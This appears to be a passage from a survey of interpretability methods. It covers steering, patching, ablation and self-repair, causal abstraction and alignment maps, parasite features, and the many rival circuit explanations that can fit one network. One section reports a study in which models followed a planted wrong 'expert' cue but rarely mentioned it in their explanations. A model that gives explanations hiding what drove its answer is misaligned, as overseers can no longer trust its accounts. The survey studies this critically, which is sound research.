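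*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) provides better evidence. It gives two scores to directions found by sparse autoencoders. The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a direction match the tokens it promotes, and the output score measures whether amplifying the direction makes those promoted tokens more likely. Few directions scored high on both. One activated strongly on the word "primary" but was useless for steering, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Amplifying another made the model write fluently about hair, but its input score was zero. The model may normally use the hair direction, for example to help predict "hair" after "she brushed her", but the steering result doesn't show whether or when it does.

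Successfully changing a fact by editing a layer of a model's weights is also weak evidence that the model normally retrieves the fact from that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the success of edits at different layers with the results of a patching method for locating facts. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in edit success on average, and the patching results explained at most another 3.2 per cent.

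### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention meant to show how a network normally works can put it into a state that never normally arises. Suppose two numbers in an activation, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge. If a researcher copies the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1), she gets (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

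Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this eventually happens with almost any shape of normal range, and found that several common methods cause such departures. They call a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use. A pernicious departure can produce exactly the output a researcher predicted, but through a mechanism that isn't involved in the network's ordinary behaviour.

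In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect interventions that worked for the wrong reason. They planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every ordinary test prompt, and could be switched off to see which successful interventions depended on them. One way to check an intervention is to measure how far the altered activation is from normal ones. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were below 0.5 because interventions that worked for the wrong reason tended to produce activations closer to normal than the others did.

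Liu and Chen's alternative confines each neuron in the later layers to the range of values seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The score was 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

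In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons with out-of-range values. This is reassuring, although the check would miss unusual combinations of values that are each within range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successes on one task relied on out-of-range neurons, but only when Liu and Chen used a method that learns which direction to swap and prevented it from using the directions that normally matter.

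### Compensation after ablation

A component can matter even if ablating it makes little difference. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another increased its effect. By Heimersheim and Nanda's account, the second layer restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation in several model families after ablating single heads. The amount varied considerably from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the effect that was lost.

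It is puzzling that training would produce backups for damage that a model never suffers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the apparent backups are counterweights that were already opposing the ablated component. Suppose component A raises the right answer's lead by 10 points, and component B responds to A's output by lowering the lead by 4, for a net gain of 6. Deleting A also removes B's opposition, so the lead falls by only 6. To a researcher who expected a fall of 10, B appears to have supplied the missing 4.

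Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their signal along a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway between. A backup that switches on after damage should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. A counterweight should respond in proportion throughout:

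$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the varied signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope, which is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted results at intermediate settings fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction).

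This is good evidence of counterweights on that task. But the researchers chose components whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity, and the results don't rule out true backups elsewhere. Either kind of compensation could hide the effect of ablating a supposed carry state, so seeing little change doesn't show that the network works without a carry.

### The replacement value

Ablation results also depend on the value that replaces the original activation. Zero may be a value that the component never takes, even though it seems neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.6 for true statements and 2.4 for false ones. Replacing the true-statement value with the false-statement value changes the activation by 0.2, whereas setting it to zero changes it by 2.6, or 13 times as much.

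Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the lead hardly changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had for questions about other capitals, so the effect of zeroing them does not show that they helped to identify the capital.

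The 12 neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. A typical activation was about 2.5 in size and differed by only about 0.12 from that neuron's average on the other questions. The model needed this roughly constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about a particular capital. The comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal this, because it tested only whether the selected neurons mattered more than others.

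### Does an explanation reuse the cause of the answer?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) also centres on whether an effect depends on the specific information a researcher has in mind. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen option X, which was always wrong. This cue raised the rate of choosing X by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with the same questions without it. The cue was clearly a cause of the answers, yet the models' explanations credited it in at most 1.8 per cent of items for three of the four models studied, and in 6.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

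In giving these explanations, the model may build a plausible story from the answer alone, or it may draw on its representation of the cue without mentioning the cue. To distinguish these possibilities, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed at X and asked the model why it had chosen X, with a cue naming either X or another wrong option, Y. If the model draws on its representation of the cue, changing that representation from X to Y should shift the explanation in the same direction as changing the cue itself.

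An intervention might also shift the explanation for reasons unrelated to which option the cue named. The study therefore compared each intervention $I_C$ with a matched null $I_0$, a control built in the same way as far as possible but without that information. Only the excess counts:

$$\text{specificity}=\Delta(I_C)-\Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta$ is the measured effect. Eftekharizadeh recommends three controls for other studies:

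- When patching from one run into another, compare sources that contain different values of the variable, and count only the difference between their effects.
- When fitting a direction, fit another by the same procedure with scrambled labels. A random direction is not enough.
- Measure how much each intervention changed the activations, because two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes.

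Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the measure of the explanation by 0.194. In the first control, activations from a run with the other cue shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue had named, so the 0.194 shift is weak evidence that the explanation was using information about the cue. With a better-matched baseline, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

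An attempt to trace the effect to a few components also failed. On one set of items, the most influential components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones of the same type in the same layers. On another set, the ratio was 1.85, below the study's minimum of 2, and the effect was too small compared with its variability.

The most promising result came from directions fitted to how activations changed when the cue named a different option. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions predicted the changes on new items with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Eftekharizadeh then removed the activation's component along the relevant direction at the last token before the answer, and measured the next-token probabilities where the explanation would begin. This had 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue itself. The effect was small but reliable, and larger than the effect of random directions that matched the overall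 pattern of variation in the activations.

Directions fitted with scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Larger edits could not explain this, because the edits were similar in size. The result failed the study's test, which was fixed in advance and required confidence that the scrambled directions reproduced less than half of the effect. A study that used only random directions for comparison might have counted the same result as a success.

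Eftekharizadeh's control is demanding because it scrambled the labels but still fitted the directions to real differences between prompts with different cues, so some information about the options may have survived. The scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fit connected. The result therefore undermines the claim that the effect was specific to the cue, but it doesn't rule out that part of the effect was.

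The evidence was even weaker in the other two models in the main comparison. The intervention had no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and its only reliable effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01 per cent as large as the effect of changing the cue.

Eftekharizadeh later added Llama-3.2-1B under the same rules, and the model passed on one measure. Replacing the component along the cue direction with its value under the other cue had an effect of 0.00047, reliably larger than the effects for the scrambled and random control directions. But the edits along the cue direction were also larger, by about three times compared with the scrambled directions and about 12 times compared with the random ones, which could explain the result.

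Another possible explanation is that the model responded to whether the cue agreed with the answer it had to explain, rather than to which option the cue named. A cue naming X agrees with that answer, while a cue naming Y contradicts it. This limitation applies to every intervention in the study.

Despite the failures in the other three models, their explanations may still depend on the cue. The third experiment changed one direction at one token, in a layer chosen because the cue was easiest to decode there. The explanation might depend on a different layer, several positions at once, or a representation that no single direction captures. The cue also remained in the prompt, so the model could have read it again when writing the explanation, bypassing the edited activation. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes that use of the cue is "not established". Showing that it is absent would require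 ruling out these other routes.

### One variable in many contexts

A rich explanation often claims that the network uses a variable that has the same effect wherever it occurs, and this claim makes the explanation easier to test. In the school algorithm for addition, for example, a carry from one two-digit sum is interchangeable with a carry from any other. Suppose a researcher fits a direction that seems to encode the carry, and copies its value from 52 + 14, which needs no carry, into 47 + 38. The answer should fall from 85 to 75, which isn't the right answer to either sum. Copying the value from 16 + 57, which does need a carry, should leave the answer at 85.

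If the network used the last-digit and size rules, the direction might instead encode the total of the last digits, which is enough to predict the carry. Copying the total of 6 from 52 + 14 could make the answer end in 6. The size rule would still place the answer between 80 and 88, so it would be 86. Copying the total of 13 from 16 + 57 would give 83.

| Sum that supplies the value copied into 47 + 38 | School algorithm | Last-digit and size rules |
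|---|---|---|
| 52 + 14 (no carry) | 75 | 86 |
| 16 + 57 (carry) | 85 | 83 |

The school algorithm predicts that the answer will drop by exactly ten whenever a researcher copies the value from a sum without a carry into a sum that needs one. She could test this on a random sample of the more than 16 million possible pairs of sums. A direction fitted with scrambled labels should not produce this pattern. If the network has a general method of addition, the direction should also work for sums written in words or embedded in a story about shopping. If it works only for sums written in digits, the evidence supports a narrower explanation.

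To show that a model uses a variable such as the carry, an intervention must have an effect that is similar across questions and also depends on the value inserted. A similar effect across questions isn't enough by itself. Setting Yavuz's 12 neurons to zero also reduced the right answer's lead by 24 per cent on new questions about capitals, but it did so because the questions shared the same signal.

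Yavuz's second experiment did find such dependence, but over a narrow range. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question asking only who the main character was. In 28 of 32 cases of this type, across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Replacing the activations of random neurons never did. The same 12 neurons also had this effect on reworded questions, but they had little influence on other two-step questions.

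This counts against the idea that those neurons hold the intermediate answer to every two-step question. It doesn't rule out a general mechanism, because the model might represent Simba and France with different neurons and still use both representations in the same way. A researcher would have to look for a shared pattern across neurons before concluding that each question has its own mechanism.

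A simple copying task produced better evidence of a general mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, where the correct next token is D. Connections that the researchers identified using tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies, and internal states from prompts with rare tokens could replace those from prompts with common ones. These results suggest that the models didn't have separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens.

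Makou and colleagues also checked that their circuit comparisons could have detected separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy in response to one cue and to answer from memorised pairs in response to another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two tasks, and the comparisons detected the difference in those models.

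## When does a network count as carrying out a given algorithm?

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network. For the school addition algorithm, for example, copying a carry from one sum into another should always change the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. But researchers have to choose which internal states correspond to "carry" and which to "no carry", and with enough freedom in that choice they can make almost any network fit almost any algorithm.

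### Matching interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to answer an older philosophical question about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to implement an algorithm. An early answer was that we must be able to map the system's states onto the algorithm's states so that the two sequences match. This is too easy to satisfy, because a rock warming in the sun passes through many distinct states, and we could label them afterwards as the steps of any program we liked. Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the algorithm. The mapping must then correctly predict what would happen if one part were in a different state, and the labels on the rock don't do this.

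Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm $A$ and the network $N$ as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for computing each one from others. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate interventions in the same direction. The requirement is that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i))=\mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the alteration and running the algorithm.

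In one of their examples, a small hand-built network checks whether two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal. One neuron computes $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$. If the numbers are equal, both neurons output zero. Otherwise, exactly one output is positive. The variable "$x_1$ equals $x_2$" therefore corresponds to whether the two neurons have the same value, and a researcher can change it by setting those neurons.

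Trained networks tend to spread one variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, which rewrites an activation of $d$ numbers as a new list of $d$ numbers, one or more of which should correspond to the variable of interest. The map must be invertible so that researchers can change an entry in the new list and convert the result back into an activation. A common choice is a rotation, which describes the same activation using rotated axes. If the carry is encoded along a direction that combines several neurons, a suitable rotation makes that direction one of the new axes.

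### Swapping one carry

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sums. The base problem is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry. The source problem is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If we replace the carry in the base problem with the source problem's carry of 0 and change nothing else, the tens come to 8 instead of 9 and the answer should be 81.

To try this on a network, a researcher can use activation patching, but replace only part of the activation. If the first entry of $\phi(h)$ is supposed to be the carry, she takes that entry from the source activation $h_s$ and the rest from the base activation $h_b$, and converts the list back:

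$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_1,\ \phi(h_b)_2,\ \ldots,\ \phi(h_b)_d\big)$$

If the network prints 81 with $h'$ in place of $h_b$, this swap has succeeded.

If the network used a stored table, there would be no reason to expect 81. The table's entries are 91 for 27 + 64 and 29 for 18 + 11. Mixing the states that select them might produce either answer, or nonsense, but a table has no component that, when replaced, would lower the answer by exactly ten across many pairs of unrelated sums. The last-digit and size rules would again give a different answer, 89, if the swapped state held the total of the last digits.

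Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. What counts as a high score depends on how the pairs are chosen. If a researcher draws two-digit sums at random, the base and the source will have the same carry 50.5 per cent of the time, and in those cases the swap should leave the output unchanged. An intervention with no effect would therefore score 50.5 per cent in a network that adds perfectly.

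Researchers usually find $\phi$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others developed. They choose a layer, a token position and the number of entries to reserve for the variable. They start with a random map, perform swaps on many pairs of inputs, compare each output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $\phi$ to reduce the errors. The network's weights stay fixed. Finally, they measure IIA on pairs they did not use for training.

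DAS trains the map so that interventions on the network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. A high IIA may mean that the search has found a variable the network uses, or that the map has learned to produce the right outputs in some other way.

### A map that does the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five conditions:

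- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. The paper shows that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost certainly satisfy the second at the start of training, and the third seems to hold for language models in practice. The paper's definition is also limited to swapped-in values that some input could produce, as in DAS.

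The proof works through the network layer by layer. In the carry example, each sum produces a different activation, so we can recover the sum from the activation. We can therefore choose $\phi$ so that each entry in the new list identifies the sum on its own. We can then use the entry reserved for the carry to identify the sum and check whether there is a carry.

After a swap, the list contains one entry that identifies 18 + 11 and others that identify 27 + 64. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we are free to choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ turns it into, and we choose one that makes the later layers output 81. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. There are in fact infinitely many, enough to give every mixture its own activation, which keeps the map invertible.

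For two-digit addition, we would have to make this choice for more than 65 million combinations of base and source. Each would work perfectly, even if the network never carried a digit. The network could be just a table of 8,100 sums, as long as it met the five conditions, because we would have built the carrying into our choice of map.

This proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited set of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained flexible maps, using the indirect-object identification task. In this task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Changing this variable's value should make the model choose the other name.

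One experiment used reversible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models were untrained and could not do the task. This result is separate from the theorem, which does not cover these models because they fail its last condition. It is also more worrying, because it shows that ordinary training can find a map that makes a network seem to implement an algorithm for a task it can't do.

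In another experiment, small networks received two pairs of vectors and determined whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair for equality fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested where the network stored the results of those checks. With flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it was less informative about where those results were stored.

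For an algorithm that copied the first vector before doing the rest of the computation, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, because the activations still seemed to contain the information. A low score may therefore be due to a limited search as much as to the network itself.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activation space but can't send each mixture to an arbitrary point. The results are encouraging for Pythia-410M, which began to learn the indirect-object task around training step 3,000. IIA with the most flexible map was near-perfect throughout training, even before that step, whereas IIA with linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and was close to perfect only at the end.

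Linear maps can miss variables that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and the definition of causal abstraction allows this. If a network encoded a carry non-linearly, a search with linear maps could miss it even if the network carried correctly. If we use only linear maps, we are therefore assuming that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. But unrestricted maps find any variable we look for, whether or not the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

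The same trade-off arose with probes, where a flexible classifier could learn arbitrary labels by itself. An alignment map can mislead in more ways, because it determines what is written into the network as well as what is read from it. This is also why linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. Even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspected that these maps, too, may partly learn the task.

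### Illusory subspaces

Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen, which they called an interpretability illusion. Suppose the relevant part of an activation in an invented network is two numbers, $(a,b)$. The first, $a$, is 1 when a sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but the later layers ignore it. The second, $b$, is 0 for every ordinary sum. Changing $b$ to −1 would make the later layers print an answer ten too low, and changing it to 1 would make the answer ten too high.

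A researcher now swaps values along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The base needs a carry, so it is at $(1,0)$, and the source is at $(-1,0)$. Writing a dot for the inner product, the result is

$$h'=h_b+\big(v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v=(1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1)$$

The answer drops by ten, as it would under the school algorithm, and a swap in the other direction raises it by ten. Yet the network never uses $a$, although $a$ differs between sums. The diagonal combines $a$ with $b$, which affects the answer but is the same for every sum unless a researcher intervenes.

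Makelov and colleagues argued that such interventions are unfaithful because they exploit the network's null space, the directions in which a change has no effect on later layers (here, the direction of $a$). Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly in the null space. Suppose another network puts sums with a carry at $(1,1)$ and sums without one at $(-1,-1)$, and its later layers again read only $b$. The researcher would find the same diagonal, and $a$ would again have no effect. But in this network $b$ encodes whether there is a carry in every ordinary sum, so the swap changes something the network uses. Wu and colleagues also argued that some of the illusions may be artefacts of how researchers evaluate their interventions, and that what counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causation.

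Wu and colleagues seem right that a direction can lie partly in the null space without being illusory. Makelov and colleagues' main warning still holds, because a swap along the diagonal succeeds in both networks. A researcher could tell the networks apart by checking $b$ on ordinary sums, where it stays at 0 in the first network and changes with the carry in the second.

### Parasite features

The later paper by Sutter and colleagues describes a broader class of false positives, for which that check may not be enough. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Unlike $a$ and $b$, the network may use both directions elsewhere. In their opening example, a model represents the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "he" and "she", and the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are". An alignment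 map could link the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" seems to change "is" to "are", even though the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

For any invertible linear map, a swap of one entry takes the form

$$h'=h_b+\big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w$$

where $r$ is the direction from which the map reads the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction in which it writes the change. A rotation forces $r$ and $w$ to be the same. Other linear maps allow them to differ, so long as $r\cdot w=1$. A parasite can then read from the sorting direction and write along $w=r+\lambda s$, where $s$ is the steering direction (taken here to be at right angles to $r$) and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the map pushes along it.

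Suppose the sorting coordinate is about 5 for sums with a carry and about −5 for sums without one, and that sums of the same kind differ by at most 0.2. With $\lambda=0.5$, swapping between the two kinds moves the activation by about 5 along the steering direction, while swapping within a kind moves it by at most 0.1. If the answer changes by ten once the activation has moved some distance between 0.1 and 5, every swap gives the result the school algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction steers the output, even if the network never connects the two directions.

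Rotations are safer, but they can still fail. A rotation can't amplify the push by increasing $\lambda$, so the proof for rotations requires the two kinds of input to be much further apart.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to just two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1B, one such map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, another made a review's topic control its sentiment, so that switching the topic between entertainment and food made the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

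These two cases are unlikely to mislead anyone, because the models' ordinary behaviour already contradicts the proposed rules. The carry is more likely to mislead, because Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right and a carry is just what we would expect to find. A 2025 interpretability benchmark had proposed the carry as a variable that the model might use, but attempts to align it using rotations had failed. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded, and without further checks this would look like the discovery of a carry that rotations had been too restrictive to find.

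Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it. They trained similar maps to make a swapped carry change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9, and reached at least 96.6 per cent accuracy for every amount. With a change of 7, for instance, the swap from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should give 84, although no sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7. High IIA with these maps is therefore very weak evidence for a carry. This doesn't prove that the carry worth 10 is spurious, since maps like these might also exist for a network with a real carry.

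They also moved activations to points across the plane formed by the two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay in separate parts of this plane, but moving an activation to any of those parts left the answer unchanged. The answer rose or fell by ten only in regions that ordinary sums did not occupy. Swapping both coordinates at once should therefore have no effect, because it moves the base to where an ordinary sum already lies. The successful swaps replaced only one coordinate, which created an unusual combination. When Sutter and colleagues applied the same analysis to ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as we would expect of a variable the model uses.

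Finally, they removed the whole plane from the activations at layer 20 and let the model continue:

| Intervention on Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on two-digit addition (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1 |
| Removing the plane found by the map | 98.8 |
| Removing a random plane (average of 10) | 99.12 |

About 45 per cent of the sums need a carry, so if the plane held the only copy of the carry and the later layers then treated every sum alike, accuracy would fall to roughly half. It fell by 0.3 points. That is slightly more than we would expect from the random planes, whose results varied by about 0.13, so the plane may contribute something, but it is unlikely to supply the carry for every sum.

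Sutter and colleagues add that models can compensate for removed components, so a small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the plane is unused. Later layers might read the two numbers again from earlier positions and recompute the carry. The model may also represent a carry non-linearly, in which case none of these maps would find it. The experiment is evidence against this particular carry, but it doesn't show how the model adds.

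How we classify this carry depends on what makes two directions "unrelated", which the paper defines only informally. It treats two directions as independent if they concern unrelated things, such as gender and number, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the network responds to the other. The first condition isn't met here, because needing a carry and adding ten to the answer are closely related. The argument for calling this carry a parasite therefore rests more on the map of the plane and the removal experiment than on the definition.

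### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues recognise that causal abstraction needs some limit on acceptable maps. They point out that if the limit is too loose, we will also make too many claims about representation, because what a state represents depends partly on its role in the algorithm. They argue that it is best to study these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. This suggests that a good alignment map should let us predict what the network will do in cases we did not use to construct the map.

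This is a good answer to the map in the triviality proof. If we built such a map from 6,000 of the 8,100 sums, choosing a destination for each mixture by hand, we couldn't use it to predict the results of swaps involving the other 2,100. Sutter and colleagues found something similar when they trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another. The flexible map no longer aligned the randomly initialised Pythia-410M with the algorithm, but it still had perfect IIA on the trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which IIA on the names used to train the maps had failed to do.

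But those familiar names had appeared in new sentences, so the flexible maps did generalise, though not far enough. The strength of the test therefore depends on which cases researchers hold back. For the carry, holding back random pairs of sums would be a weak test, because the training data would still include every digit in every position. Holding back all sums with a 7 in the last place would make the test harder to pass by memorising.

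Making generalisation part of the definition also raises a difficulty. The theorem guarantees a single map that is perfect on all inputs, including any we hold back. A requirement to generalise can therefore exclude trivial maps only if it concerns how we find the map, such as whether we could learn it from some of the data. But then whether a network implements an algorithm would depend on how we train the map, which seems wrong for a fact about the network. It seems better to treat successful generalisation as evidence that the network implements the algorithm, although this leaves the definition as permissive as before.

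Parasite features are harder to exclude because they can generalise well. The map that made a review's topic control its sentiment worked on nouns and adjectives that were absent from its training data. If one direction reliably separates food from entertainment and another reliably changes the sentiment, a map that joins them will work on new reviews too. Both regularities are real, and the only error is treating them as one variable.

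To detect a parasite, we need to test predictions about other kinds of intervention as well as new inputs. If Llama's plane contained the carry that the model uses, removing the plane should ruin many sums, and swapping both its coordinates should change the answer. We can also check, without intervening, whether the supposed carry state indicates "no carry" when Llama's answer is ten too low. The parasite predicts the results of swaps like those DAS trained it on, but it fails the removal test and, judging by the map of the plane, would also fail the double swap.

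So the appeal to generalisation and prediction can answer both results if "prediction" covers more than IIA on held-out inputs. Even then, a failed prediction would not be conclusive, because a second route to the answer could hide the loss of a real carry. For Llama, researchers could test this by removing the plane while also preventing later layers from reading the two numbers again, then comparing the result with the effect of blocking that second reading alone. If removing the plane still made almost no difference, the reason could not be that later layers had recomputed the carry from the original numbers.

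## Can several mechanistic explanations fit the same network?

The supposed carry in Llama passed one test but failed others, so more testing could rule it out. But sometimes several explanations of the same network pass every test researchers apply. Unrestricted alignment maps make this almost inevitable, because they let any algorithm for a task fit nearly any network that performs it, but it also happens with much simpler methods. Whether this is a problem depends on how the explanations differ. They may attribute different capacities to the network, or they may differ only in which parts they identify as performing the computation.

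### What a circuit has to pass

Researchers usually judge a circuit by three criteria. It is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it, complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Makou and colleagues measure something close to this in three numbers. If $E$ is the set of all connections in the network and $C$ the set in the circuit, they are

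$$\text{accuracy of } C \text{ alone},\qquad \text{accuracy of } E \text{ without } C,\qquad |C|/|E|$$

A good circuit has a high first number, a second number near zero and a small third one.

These criteria would pick out a single explanation if only one circuit met them and its parts had only one reasonable interpretation. A little redundancy is enough to prevent that. For example, in the network where two attention heads each calculate the carry, either head is enough. A circuit with only one of these heads is faithful and minimal but not complete. Adding the other head makes the circuit complete but no longer minimal, because either head could then be removed without any loss.

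### Thousands of explanations for exclusive-or

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build exclusive-or from simpler logic gates, including

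$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$
$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

The two formulas agree on all four possible inputs but have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, and 85 of them computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each of these 85, they listed every way of labelling the neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

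One neuron can be read as two different logic gates, depending on which activations we count as "on". Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, A and B, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and "A and B" if we raise the threshold to 1.5. The labels of later neurons have to fit the threshold we choose, which rules out some combinations of labels but can leave many others.

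Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms instead of circuits. They took two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for neurons whose states corresponded to the intermediate steps, accepting only mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was carried out.

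As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70 per cent of the network's components.

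Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. When networks with three neurons per hidden layer learned several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. Méloux and colleagues had expected networks trained on more tasks to use their neurons more efficiently. Language models learn many tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are also much larger, and these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

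Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. Counting parts also can't help us choose between labellings of the same circuit, since they all have the same parts.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use search algorithms that return one. Copying experiments by Makou and colleagues show how much that circuit can depend on chance. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. For each model, they extracted three circuits for each of four bands of word frequency and three for a mixture of all four.

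The search starts with the whole network and removes any connection whose loss changes the output by less than a set amount. If either of two routes is enough to produce the output, the search removes one, and the other then becomes necessary. A slight difference in the prompts can determine which one remains.

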